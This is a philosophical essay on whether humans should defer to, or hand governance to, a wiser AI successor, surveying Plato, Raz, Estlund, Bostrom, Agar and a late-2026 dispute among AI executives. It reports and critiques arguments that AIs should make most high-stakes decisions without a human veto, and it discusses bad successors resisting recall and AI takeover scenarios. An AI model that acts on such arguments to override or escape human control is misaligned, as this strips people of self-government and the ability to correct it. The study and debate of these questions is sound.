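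A greater mind could be ahead of humans in two ways. After a thousand years of inquiry, it might know the answers to questions that people ask now, such as whether fish feel pain. Or it might have replaced some of those questions with better ones. If a medieval physician had asked a modern doctor how best to balance a patient's four humours, the doctor would first have had to explain that the humours don't exist. People can defer to a greater mind on the questions they already ask, much as they defer to other experts. But if the questions have changed, people may be unable to state what they are supposed to believe. The successor might translate its view into the words "humans should step aside", but nobody else could check whether the translation was accurate.

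This could well happen with questions that already confuse philosophers, such as how to compare a large population with a smaller and happier one. It seems less likely with the claim that torturing children for fun is wrong. The comparison with ants also exaggerates the difficulty, because humans, unlike ants, can ask for reasons and can understand "you will all die" without understanding how it would happen. Conitzer considers whether humans could learn to follow everything important with enough help, but he doubts it, noting that people still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century of work.

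If human concepts are as narrow as Conitzer fears, people might be unable to refute what a successor said about right and wrong. But they would also lack many of the tests that could show that the successor deserved their trust, so the narrowness of their concepts doesn't favour deference.

### An AI told to do what is right

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom discusses a way to use a superior moral judge without first agreeing on what is right. Engineers would give an AI the goal of doing whatever is morally right and rely on its greater intelligence to work out what that is. This would keep them from building in their own moral mistakes. An AI built in 1700 around its makers' values might still defend slavery today. The proposal also addresses the worry that a brilliant judge of morality might not care about acting morally, since doing so would be the AI's goal. The engineers would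 still have to get the AI to understand what people mean by "morally right", and Bostrom recognises that the phrase might not refer to anything.

An AI built to do what is morally right could be dangerous for humans even if it worked. Bostrom considers the possibility that the right act is always the one that produces the most pleasure. The AI might then convert all the matter it could reach into whatever produced pleasure most efficiently. Human brains are unlikely to be the most efficient arrangement, so it would probably kill everyone. Conitzer similarly asks whether people would accept the right outcome if it meant letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a particular kind of lizard.

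Bostrom suggests the milder goal of having the AI do what humans would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, as long as this was morally permissible. That would protect humans if morality allows people to do less than the best, as most people believe, but not if morality requires the best. He also points out that if morality requires maximizing pleasure, leaving the Milky Way to humans would sacrifice very little of it, because the AI could still use about a hundred billion other galaxies. This resembles the bargain in Forethought's newsletter, which would leave nearby space to present human values.

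An AI of this kind would act on its moral conclusions, while an adviser only reports them. When an adviser says that humans should step aside, people can suspect a fault and look for it, as the man in the illustration would. If Bostrom's AI reached the same conclusion, people might learn of it only when it began to replace them. Its makers could require it to explain its conclusions and wait for approval before acting, but then people would again have to decide whether to believe it.

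## Whether better judgement gives a right to govern

Believing an adviser is different from owing it obedience. Suppose a successor with an excellent record tells a man that he ought to leave his job and retrain as a nurse. He believes the successor but stays in his job, so he is acting against his own view of what is best. He is also disobeying a rightful authority only if knowing best gives the successor a right to command him, and among humans knowing best usually doesn't give anyone that right.

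### Plato's navigator

Plato makes the classic case for rule by the wise in the *Republic*. Socrates says that cities will have no rest from their troubles until philosophers become kings or kings become philosophers. He expects ridicule and answers it with a story about a ship. The owner is the biggest and strongest man aboard, but he is a little deaf and short-sighted and knows little about sailing. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, though none of them has learned how, and they insist that nobody can teach it. They drug the owner, help themselves to the stores, and praise whoever is best at getting them control of the ship. They think the one man who has studied the winds and the stars is a useless stargazer.

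Plato argues that governing takes knowledge, as navigation does, and that few people have it. He also saw the danger in giving those few unlimited power, so his rulers own no gold and almost no private property. They study until they are fifty, and they govern reluctantly because they would rather do philosophy. Callicles thought the wise should have more than other people, but Plato's rulers have less. Even so, Plato expected his city to decay eventually.

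In the *Laws*, his last work, Plato is even more pessimistic about human rulers, writing that no human being can hold unchecked power without becoming arrogant and unjust. In a myth he retells there, the god Cronus understood this and put spirits of a better kind in charge of cities, just as people take charge of oxen themselves instead of leaving it to other oxen. A wise and benevolent successor would be much like those spirits, so the myth is perhaps the closest ancient parallel to the modern proposal.

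The ship story supports Plato less than it seems to. Passengers normally decide which harbour they want, and the navigator's expertise is in reaching it. Plato would answer that philosophers know what is good, so they also know the best destination, and a successor with superior moral judgement might know it too. But in his own story, the ship belongs to someone other than the navigator. An owner who ignores the best navigator aboard is foolish, but he still owns the ship. Plato needs a reason why knowing how to sail, or even which harbour is best, would entitle someone else to take over the ship.

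### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a more modest reason to obey those who know better. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer is the "service conception", on which authorities are legitimate only if they help their subjects do what the subjects already have reason to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

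- *Normal justification*: the subject would act more in line with the reasons that already apply to her if she let the authority's directives guide her than if she didn't.
- *Independence*: the matter is one on which acting rightly is more important than deciding for oneself.
- *Dependence*: the authority bases its directives on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to its subjects.

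A directive that meets these conditions replaces some of the subject's own reasons. If two business partners take a quarrel over money to an arbitrator, they can't treat his ruling as one more argument and resume the quarrel, because that would make going to him pointless.

A successor could easily meet the normal justification condition in many areas. Suppose it routes aircraft, sets drug doses and orders evacuations before floods, and makes far fewer mistakes than any human agency. A mother would protect her children better by leaving home when it tells her to than by studying the river herself. Raz's theory would give the successor authority over such matters, possibly more than any government has. Raz thinks an expert pharmacologist may not be bound by the government's judgement about which drugs are safe, since she knows as much as the officials do. If the successor knew more than every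 pharmacologist, nobody could claim that exemption from its authority.

Suppose that the successor can also predict which of a woman's suitors would make her happiest, and is right far more often than she is. The normal justification condition is met again, but the independence condition is not. Raz values autonomy, meaning people's ability to shape their own lives through the projects and relationships they choose. As Kirby explains, this can make it better for someone to decide for herself even when another person would decide better. The woman might be wise to ask for the successor's opinion, but its order to marry one of the men would have no authority. The same seems true of choosing a career or religion and deciding whether to have children.

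The independence condition less clearly protects a people's choice of government. One vote among millions does little to shape the voter's life, so Raz's reason for protecting a choice of husband doesn't obviously apply. But if a country with honest, efficient officials annexed a neighbour with corrupt ones and improved its hospitals, most people would think it had wronged the neighbour's citizens. They seem to value a people's control over its common life as well as a person's control over her own. This case is more disputable than the marriage example, because a people's decisions also bind the citizens who voted against them.

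The independence condition also becomes easier to meet as the stakes for other people rise. A person can reasonably insist on choosing their own career, even if they choose badly, but not on deciding for themselves how fast to drive past a school. Much of what governments do, from regulating medicines to preventing epidemics, is more like setting a speed limit than choosing a career. Raz's theory could therefore give a successor authority over much of public policy but not over private life.

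Under the dependence condition, a successor's order that humans make room for it would have to be based on reasons humans already had. The order couldn't create a reason to leave, though if humans already had good reasons, the successor could perhaps tell them how to do it in an orderly way. Someone who wants to show that humanity should step aside therefore still has to find a reason other than the successor's order.

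Raz added in 2006 that subjects must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, since otherwise they would follow the right one only by luck. A successor whose judgement nobody could check would then have no authority, however sound that judgement was. Kirby argues that this requirement conflicts with Raz's view that a government may act on true beliefs about the good life even when some citizens hold false ones, because those citizens may never accept that the government meets Raz's conditions for legitimacy. In Kirby's view, Raz has to give up either this account of government or his claim that people who obey an authority still rely on their own judgement. Dropping the knowability requirement would have the odd result that a successor could have authority over people who could not tell it from a fraud.

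Other critics think that the service conception misses what authority is. Himma makes this objection in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*. If a woman who lives alone ignores the successor's flood warning and drowns, she has been unwise, but it is hard to see whom she has wronged. If she keeps her children in the house with her, she has wronged them. If the successor had a right to her obedience, she would also have wronged the successor in both cases, but she has not. Raz's conditions may show when obeying is sensible, or even when people owe it to third parties, without showing that whoever gives the orders has a right to rule.

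Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the soundness of democratic decisions can't fully explain their authority. A governing party that loses a fair election usually has a duty to hand over office, even if it is certain the winners will govern worse. This duty comes at least partly from other citizens' equal right to a say. A successor whose only claim to rule was that it governed well would lack this source of authority.

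### "Who made you boss?"

Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy*, begins with the observation that it is natural to think the wise should rule, yet almost nobody now accepts it. David Estlund calls rule by those who know best "epistocracy". As the group blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians summarises his analysis, the case for it consists of three claims:

1. Some answers to political questions are true.
2. Some citizens know more of these truths than others, or are more reliable at finding them.
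3. This greater knowledge justifies giving them political authority over the rest.

Estlund accepts that there are political truths and that some people know more of them, but he denies that their knowledge gives them authority over others. He calls that inference the expert/boss fallacy. One can always tell an expert, "You may know better, but who made you boss?" A dietitian may know better than her relatives what they should eat, but she has no right to impose a diet on them.

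He also argues, in his book *Democratic Authority* (2008), that an answer to that question must justify anyone's power in terms acceptable to all qualified points of view. "Qualified" excludes views that are crazy or vicious but includes many that are mistaken. A justification does not justify power to people who accept it only because they believe a falsehood, so Plato's city would fail this test. Its rulers teach the citizens a myth in which a god mixed gold into the souls of those fit to govern.

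Estlund applied the requirement in a debate at Cato Unbound (2006) with the economist Bryan Caplan, who was willing to give economists or graduates more political power. Some citizens might suspect that graduates have biases that cancel out the benefits of their education. Estlund claims that this suspicion would be reasonable given the history of such arrangements, though he doesn't claim that it is correct. He thinks a reasonable suspicion is enough to prevent the graduates' knowledge from justifying their power to everyone.

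People would have stronger grounds for suspecting a successor. If it were artificial, a company or a government would have trained it, and it might have absorbed its makers' interests or acquired some of its own. But if a successor had governed a hundred volunteer cities superbly for a century, perhaps no reasonable person would still deny that it judged better than humans. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique, argues that Estlund's appeal to reasonable disagreement does not rule out some forms of epistocracy.

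Even if every doubt were resolved, we could still ask who made the successor boss. Everyone in an office may agree that one colleague would make the best manager, but she can't start giving orders unless someone appoints her. Estlund accepts that such appointments can be legitimate, and says in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that his question about who made someone boss sometimes has a satisfactory answer. So humans could perhaps make a wise successor boss by choosing it. Raz would add that their consent isn't enough, because he thinks that, apart from marginal cases, consent can't justify an authority that serves its subjects badly.

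The critique also gives its own reason why better judges need not govern better. Different ways of making decisions can make different options available. In a drought, a town that votes for water rationing may find that most households comply. If an expert imposes the same limits by decree, people may drill secret wells. The expert would choose better than the town from any given list of options, but willing cooperation may not be on her list. A successor might have options that no town has, so this doesn't settle which would govern better, but it does show that comparing their judgement isn't enough to decide.

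In Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006), Caplan gives Estlund a good reply, which is that majorities also boss people around. If a panel of economists stops voters from imposing a tariff, it prevents the majority from giving orders to consumers. He adds that if it is arrogant to rule others because one knows better, it must be more arrogant to rule them without knowing better. Estlund agrees that a majority is also a boss and needs a justification. He argues that democracy can reach better decisions than chance would, without ranking some citizens above others in a way that reasonable people could reject. But "better than chance" is a modest standard, especially compared with the record of a successor that hardly ever made a serious mistake.

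### People who pay for other people's self-rule

Suppose a new disease is spreading, and a successor proposes a quarantine that would save 200,000 more lives than the government's plan would. The government's advisers agree with the forecast, but ministers choose their own plan because they think humans should run human affairs. The people who die as a result include infants and citizens who wanted the quarantine. Their families would take little comfort from knowing that the country governed itself. Enoch's defence minister had a duty not to risk other people's lives just so that she could decide for herself, and a whole country seems to have the same duty.

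Jason Brennan answers Estlund directly, as Caplan reports in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. Brennan claims only that incompetent people shouldn't exercise power over others, so he doesn't need to claim that competent people deserve it. A defendant could legitimately complain if his jurors had slept through the evidence and convicted him on a coin toss, and their wish to take part in public life wouldn't answer his complaint. Brennan thinks that people subject to a badly informed electorate have a similar complaint.

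In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog extends the complaint to beings with no vote. The essay, written while the author was a visiting scholar at Forethought, is a personal argument for letting AIs make most high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog argues that wild animals count for almost nothing in politics and that humans might neglect digital minds just as badly. Bostrom has estimated that there could one day be a quadrillion digital minds for every human. Bentham's Bulldog warns against taking that figure literally, but infers that AI rule could benefit billions of beings for each human who lost a say.

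Bentham's Bulldog argues against letting AIs advise while humans decide, because people seldom act on moral advice they dislike. Many who conclude that eating meat is wrong go on eating it, and voters who heard that wild animals' suffering was a moral emergency would probably be unmoved. He compares giving humans a veto over a wiser AI to letting a beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

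The comparison with chess is only partly apt. Both players want to win, so the only question is which move is best, whereas voters also disagree about what they want. It also matters who is affected by the result. If the beginner is playing for himself in a park, he is entitled to reject Carlsen's suggestion, even if he then loses, and Carlsen has no right to make the move for him. The case would be different if strangers would die whenever the beginner lost.

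In many countries a competent adult may refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds, even if she will die without it. If she refuses one for her small child, a court will often order it anyway. Her right to decide covers her own body, but her child has a claim that limits it. The reply from grave errors is right that self-rule can't outweigh every other consideration. A country that could save 200,000 lives by following a successor's quarantine plan probably ought to follow it.

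But the court that orders the transfusion authorises only one treatment, and the parents can appeal. It doesn't give the surgeon authority over the family. Similarly, a judge who dismisses a jury for sleeping doesn't let the most intelligent spectator decide the verdict. Brennan's argument can show that a ruler is unfit without showing that any particular replacement has a right to rule. People who worry about neglected digital minds could ban cruelty to them, appoint guardians to speak for them, or create fewer of them.

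Bentham's Bulldog suggests another route, giving digital minds political rights. There might be so many of them that they would end up making nearly all decisions, and the essay presents this as an extension of liberal democracy. If it is, the argument no longer depends on wisdom, because a foolish digital mind would have the same vote as a brilliant one. It depends on what digital minds are owed and on how to count voters who could make many copies of themselves just before an election.

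Bentham's Bulldog also points out that children can't vote and few people mind. Adults govern children for the children's own good, but only until the children can govern themselves. Plato says in the *Republic* that adults keep control until they have set up a ruler within the child, and then let him go free. A successor that ruled humans because it was wiser might never reach the point of letting them go.

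In another paper, Estlund takes seriously the possibility that democrats have no good reply to the prospect of better rule by the wise, though he isn't persuaded that this prospect defeats the case for democracy.

### The handover dispute

In November 2026 the heads of AI companies began to quarrel openly over this question. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 25 November that rival executives were attacking the view that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Her unnamed sources described this view as common inside Anthropic. People familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees had come to agree that humans would hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. As Mills describes the reasoning, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational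 or even unethical once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control, and that Anthropic trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

Mills also listed some of Amodei's earlier remarks. In February he had told the New York Times that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024 he had predicted that AIs would lead research and give orders to humans. She added that he had spoken of many cases in which humans would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

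Amodei answered the same day in a post that NDTV Profit printed in full. He said it was absurd to suggest that he wanted to "surrender human free will", and called handing government to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes faster and better decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but argued that even if it were true, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He said this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

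The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his previous remarks on the topic. He did address one comment, that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be necessary to defend democracy, and said it didn't distinguish him from his rivals. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest he could find to contrary evidence was a slide from a 2023 company presentation, which he doubted had gone through full corporate approval.

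Earlier in the month, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" and that this requirement should ultimately constrain AI progress, according to the Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. On 18 November he told the New York Times that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

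Four days later, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He said the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path" to avoid one. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian, who broadly agreed with the post but complained that Wang offered no alternative and didn't say that Meta would slow down. Amodei similarly complained that unnamed rivals repeated slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, sided with Amodei against the slogans.

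Amodei, Altman and Wang all publicly reject handing government to AI. All three also sell AI or compete to build it, so each has a commercial motive to appear to be on the public's side. Their statements are weak evidence of what employees say in private, which was the subject of the Axios report.

Amodei's argument can be judged separately from his motives. Like Estlund, he grants for the sake of argument that an autocrat would decide better, but denies that this would entitle the autocrat to rule. Whether the argument transfers to AI "word for word" depends on why one objects to autocracy. Some people object that autocrats are vain, greedy and badly informed. A good enough AI might have none of these faults, like the spirits in Plato's myth. Others object that nobody may rule people who have had no say in it, and this applies to an AI however wise it is. Amodei relies on the second objection,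 so his comparison holds. It would fail only if the AIs were themselves citizens who had won a fair vote. His claim that we should "never" trade any self-determination for security is harder to defend, because governments sometimes suspend elections in wartime, and his rule would forbid that even to prevent a massacre.

### Delegating tasks and ceding government

Amodei accused the Axios report of confusing rule by AI with the automation of particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He wrote that automation could save many lives but may need limits where it would destroy jobs too quickly or let AI build its own successors without meaningful human supervision.

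A couple who hire a builder may leave hundreds of decisions to him, and he may know far more about houses than they do, but they still decide what kind of house they want and can stop the work. If he decided who would live there, he would no longer be carrying out a task for them. A city that lets an AI time its traffic lights is in the couple's position, but one that lets an AI decide what its citizens should pay in tax, and what the money is for, has given up a large part of its government. Mowshowitz makes much the same point when he calls the Axios framing uncharitable, since anyone who uses an AI to write code already lets it make some decisions.

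Many decisions are partly technical and partly political, such as how an AI that allocates hospital beds should weigh a young patient's chances against an old one's. The philosopher Anne Jeffrey, who defends "limited epistocracy", suggests a way of handling them. Governments already give power to expert institutions in areas such as public health, and she argues that this can be compatible with political inclusion if the institutions' directives leave citizens several real options. A successor might work out three ways of halving a country's emissions and let parliament choose. This would preserve a good deal of self-government, but the successor would still have considerable power because it chose the options. If it left out a plan that parliament would have preferred, people might not notice.

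People could also lose control without deciding to. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, writing in his own name, imagines a firm whose AIs do its research, negotiate its contracts and allocate its capital better than people could. Human managers only slow the firm down, so competition gives them a strong reason to give up control. If this happens across the economy, humans lose their primacy even though each firm has only delegated tasks. Ball opposes this outcome. He told a Harvard audience that the industry's consensus exists because people think such a future is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

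In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes the same resignation in San Francisco, where an employee of a large AI lab told her he expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule everyone. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he couldn't see any other option. Like Sutton's prediction of succession, his remark doesn't imply that the AI would have a right to rule.

### Whether people could take power back

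Bentham's Bulldog compares AI rule to representative democracy, in which voters already hand decisions to people they hope are wiser. The comparison leaves out that voters can remove a representative at the next election, which gives her a reason not to disappoint them.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much this matters. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a successor would govern well, making each year one unit better than it would be under human rule, and a 10% chance that it would govern terribly, making each year 20 units worse. Over fifty years, the expected value of an irrevocable handover is:

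(0.9 × 1 × 50) − (0.1 × 20 × 50) = 45 − 100 = −55

If people could always take power back after one terrible year, it would be:

(0.9 × 1 × 50) − (0.1 × 20 × 1) = 45 − 2 = 43

The same confidence in the successor supports a reversible handover but counts heavily against an irreversible one. Between these extremes, if people manage to take power back in a fraction *r* of the cases in which the successor turns out badly, the expected value is −55 + 98*r*, which is positive only if *r* is above about 56%. The expected value then depends entirely on how well recall works against a bad successor, which is the kind most likely to resist, so showing that a benevolent successor would resign when asked doesn't change the calculation.

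Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most decisions only to AIs that had shown no sign of scheming, had proved good at philosophy, had stable preferences but remained willing to revise their values, and had already done well at lower-stakes work such as running a company. Governments might also require AIs from several companies to agree on a plan, which would make it harder for one company to secretly favour its own interests. If the handover came early, Bentham's Bulldog thinks there should be a legal process for humans to take power back, similar to a constitutional convention.

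A legal process might not be enough. A firm that dismisses all its engineers can lawfully hire new ones, but it may no longer have anyone who understands its machines well enough to train them. The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to the company's filing. Anthropic could presumably still go back to writing its code by hand, though slowly. A society that had relied on AIs for everything from farming to lawmaking for fifty years might find it much harder to resume that work itself, even if the AIs did nothing to stop it.

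Some people want to wait until they are sure before handing over power. Bentham's Bulldog replies that keeping power in human hands can be irreversible too, since humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, and that it isn't obvious why it is safer for humans to hold power that may pass to AI than for AI to hold power that may pass back. One difference is that humans who stay in charge can hand over power later if they change their minds, while humans who have handed it to something far more capable can take it back only if it lets them. Waiting therefore usually keeps more options open, but it also does harm, including to patients who die of a disease that the successor would have cured.

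Mowshowitz doubts that humans could stay in charge for long. As far as he can tell, every alternative to letting AIs take over is either worse or would collapse once superintelligence exists. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes that humans keep control by using trustworthy AIs to monitor others and to stay ahead of dangerous ones. Mowshowitz thinks even this would require a cap on the speed of progress, and says that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. He knows of only one other plan that isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI.

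Mowshowitz and Bentham's Bulldog both think that humans who share the world with superintelligence will probably end up not making the important decisions, though Bentham's Bulldog hopes for this under the right conditions and Mowshowitz wishes someone had a better plan. If they are right, people who care about governing themselves have to act before such a system exists. An agreement not to build one would come under the same pressure that Ball describes between firms, since each company or country would gain by breaking it first. But companies and countries can at least monitor and punish one another, which humans might be unable to do to a superintelligence.

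## Whether a higher being's interests would count for more

A successor with no right to govern could still have strong claims on humans. People who would clear a colony of rats to build a hospital think a rat's life matters less than a patient's, but they don't claim authority over the rats. If a successor's life mattered more than a human's, humans might have to make room for it even if it was neither kind nor wise.

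### Stronger interests and higher status

*Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) explains that anyone who harms a being with moral status needs a justification that takes the harm into account. Philosophers usually say that ordinary adult humans have *full* moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, this mainly means a very strong presumption against killing them, experimenting on them or directly making them suffer.

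People can owe one being more than another without giving it a higher moral status. A nurse with one dose of morphine gives it to the man with the crushed leg, not the man with the bruised elbow, because he has more at stake. If the men swapped injuries, she would give it to the other man. If one man had a higher status, his pain would count for more because of the kind of being he was, even if both men had the same injury and felt the same pain.

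In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued against utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. He imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from whatever it consumes than anyone else loses by going without. A utilitarian would apparently have to give it everything, even people to eat if it enjoyed eating them enough. Nozick thought this was unacceptable and considered it a flaw in the theory. Utilitarians would count the monster's pleasure exactly as they would count the same amount of pleasure in a child, so its interests would prevail because it gains so much more, not because it has a higher status.

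If the monster were full, it would lose its claim to the cake and the child could have it. A being of higher status would still take priority over the child even when both had the same amount at stake.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing* (2026), describes three ways a being might matter more than humans. The first is to have much more of something that already matters, such as happiness, rationality or the ability to flourish in friendship and creative work. He sees a problem with this route, though some may find it appealing. We don't normally think people deserve more moral consideration because they feel more joy and misery or are more rational. If humans count equally because they all pass some threshold, a successor that passed it by a huge margin might only be their equal.

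### Equality above a line

Allen Buchanan defends a threshold of this kind in "Moral Status and Human Enhancement" (2009). He thinks that persons have their status because they can reason about what to do and hold one another accountable for it, and that being better at this doesn't raise anyone's status. Similarly, a racing champion has no more right to use the road than someone who barely passed the driving test. According to Nicholas Agar's *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (2012), Buchanan says that if humans made someone far more rational, the result "presumably would be an enhanced person".

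Several philosophers find a threshold for moral status hard to defend. Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, reports an objection from Stan Husi. A being just above the threshold would lose a great deal of status if it lost a little of the relevant capacity, but would gain none however much that capacity grew. Husi thinks this asymmetry needs a compelling reason and doesn't find one. Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, argues that any such threshold is arbitrary because it attaches a major moral difference to an insignificant difference between minds. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) replies that crossing a threshold changes a being's status only moderately. On that view the threshold is less arbitrary but also less special, so a further threshold above humans would be less surprising.

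Buchanan's account offers a reason for the asymmetry. If a being can respond to reasons, others have to reason with it instead of manipulating it like an object, and they can hold it responsible for what it does. A dog that became able to respond to reasons would gain these protections, but a person who became much better at it would already have them, and it is hard to say what further protection of comparable importance she could gain.

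Any view that bases moral status on mental capacity has difficulty accounting for infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, observes that most people would accept killing a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human adult, but nobody would suggest killing a disabled human for this purpose, even one with lower mental capacities than the chimpanzee. McMahan thinks no one has shown how to reconcile these beliefs. If capacity determines status, the successionists' argument for ranking a successor above humans also implies that some humans rank below chimpanzees. If something else protects disabled humans, such as belonging to the human species, a successor's greater intelligence may not put it above anyone.

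### Status by degrees

In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), Shelly Kagan argues that a being's moral status rises with its psychological capacities, so that a given amount of pain matters less in a mouse than in a person. He doesn't want people to rank one another by intelligence, and suggests that in practice morality should recognise only a few broad levels. But by the same reasoning, a being with greater psychological capacities than ours could have a higher status than people.

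Kagan's approach also allows rights to come in degrees. In one version, nobody may inflict a harm of size *h* on a being unless doing so produces a benefit of at least *m* × *h*, where *m* rises with the being's status. A mouse might have an *m* of 2 and a human an *m* of 1,000, and a successor's *m* could be higher.

In a comment on an internet forum, Delon doubts that status should change how much a being's welfare counts. He can't see why a property unrelated to what can harm or benefit someone should determine how to treat them. Suppose a mouse and a mathematician feel the same pain for the same length of time. The mathematician's ability to do algebra doesn't make her pain worse. If her intelligence makes her dread what the pain means, she has more at stake, but a comparison of their interests already includes that dread. This objection seems strong when applied to suffering. It is less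 clear that it explains why killing is wrong, since many people think that killing a person violates a right that a mouse doesn't have, regardless of how much each would have benefited from living longer.

Gray thinks enhancement would lower a being's status. He argues that status should depend on vulnerability, and that radically enhanced beings could probably control their own mental states. Someone who could turn down her pain and grief at will would need less protection. But this seems to confuse status with interests again. A patient under anaesthetic who doesn't need more morphine still has the same status, so it would be wrong for a surgeon to steal her kidney.

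Another proposal ties status to moral goodness. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence and moral standing*, Ćirković and Katić (2022) treat advanced moral reasoning and consistently acting on it as jointly sufficient for superior moral status. They infer that people have a duty to support the search for intelligent aliens, because some may be morally superior and could teach humans to be better. That could be a good reason to listen for them. But a cruel person's pain counts as much as a kind person's. If goodness doesn't raise status among humans, we would need a further argument to show that it does among aliens.

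### From rocks and sheep to post-persons

Almost everyone in the debate accepts that status can rise up to the human level. If scientists gave a dog the reasoning and self-awareness of a person, most philosophers in Kant's tradition would say that its status had risen, as Powell, in *The biomedical enhancement of moral status*, notes. They disagree about whether a person could rise further and become a *post-person*, a being whose moral status is higher than that of a human person. Agar argues that this is likely:

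1. There are at least three levels of moral status. Rocks have none, sentient animals such as sheep have some, and persons have more.
2. Mental capacities such as practical reasoning separate persons from sheep.
3. These capacities have no upper limit. Someone could in principle know everything about English, but nobody could ever know all of mathematics, and practical reasoning is more like mathematics.
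4. Since the small range of minds that humans have observed contains three levels, the vast range above it probably contains at least one more.

The argument must explain why all humans are equal despite their different abilities. Agar borrows an answer from the philosopher Thomas Douglas, who distinguishes strong from weak thresholds. No improvement above a strong threshold makes any difference, while very large improvements above a weak one may, though moderate ones don't. For example, a language school might put everyone with a fair grasp of Spanish in its intermediate class, despite the differences between them, and still have an advanced class. If personhood is a weak threshold, all humans can be equal even if there is a higher level.

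Nobody can say what would qualify a being for that higher level, and Buchanan counts this against the idea. Agar replies that humans should expect this difficulty. He argues that fully understanding a form of reasoning means being able to do it, just as someone who understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem should be able to work through the main steps of its proof. A mere person who fully grasped the reasoning of post-persons would therefore be a post-person, though not a very intelligent one.

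This reply is weaker than it seems, because people can describe some abilities they don't have. A tone-deaf physicist, for example, can explain exactly what perfect pitch is. Perhaps advanced moral reasoning is different, because you have to follow a reason to see why it matters. But if so, we should expect human ignorance whether or not post-persons are possible, so that ignorance supports neither side.

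Agar's remaining argument is an induction from three levels of moral status to a higher one. Agar compares it to the search for intelligent life in space, and thinks it is stronger because it extrapolates from three levels rather than from one inhabited planet. But one of the three is the zero status of rocks, which have no interests to harm. Each level above that also came with a new kind of capacity, first feeling and then reasoning about what to do. If the pattern continues, a being with another new capacity would have a higher status, but the pattern gives little reason to expect the same for a being that only reasons much better than humans do. Agar's evidence also includes humans, whose abilities vary widely without any difference in status.

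Schwitzgebel's second route fits the pattern better. A sea turtle can feel pleasure and pain but can't understand cryptocurrency or, presumably, ethics. Humans have both kinds of capacity, and a successor might have a third, "Z", that humans can't even imagine. People who think that moral status depends on several features have no clear reason to suppose that humans have them all. That is a reason to keep an open mind, but it doesn't support a particular successor's claim to higher status, because someone would still have to establish that the successor had Z and that Z mattered morally.

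### Accepting their verdict on their own status

Agar proposes asking the enhanced beings themselves. If they are sincere, know all the morally relevant facts that humans know and more, and lack human limits of imagination, their judgement about moral status should be better than ours. The claim that 0.999 recurring equals 1 seems absurd to him, but he believes it because better mathematicians do. In the same way, he thinks humans would have reason to accept a post-person's conclusion that it matters more than they do.

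The example of 0.999 recurring makes deference look easier than it would be, because anyone who knows some algebra can check that the number equals 1. If *x* is 0.999 recurring, then 10*x* is 9.999 recurring, and subtracting the first from the second gives 9*x* = 9, so *x* = 1. On Agar's own account, humans could not check the reasoning of post-persons in a comparable way. They would have to rely on moral testimony from an adviser with a great deal to gain, and to assume that the adviser is sincere, which Agar stipulates.

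David Wasserman, a bioethicist then at Yeshiva University, replied to Agar in the same journal. He doubts that humans would have good reason to accept such a verdict, or that enhanced beings would be likely to reach it in good faith. Agar assumes that experts can eventually settle moral questions by reasoning, as they do mathematical ones. Wasserman calls this assumption extreme even for a moral realist. Michael Smith, the philosopher Agar cites, had pointed only to a gradual consensus on matters such as slavery, women's rights and democracy.

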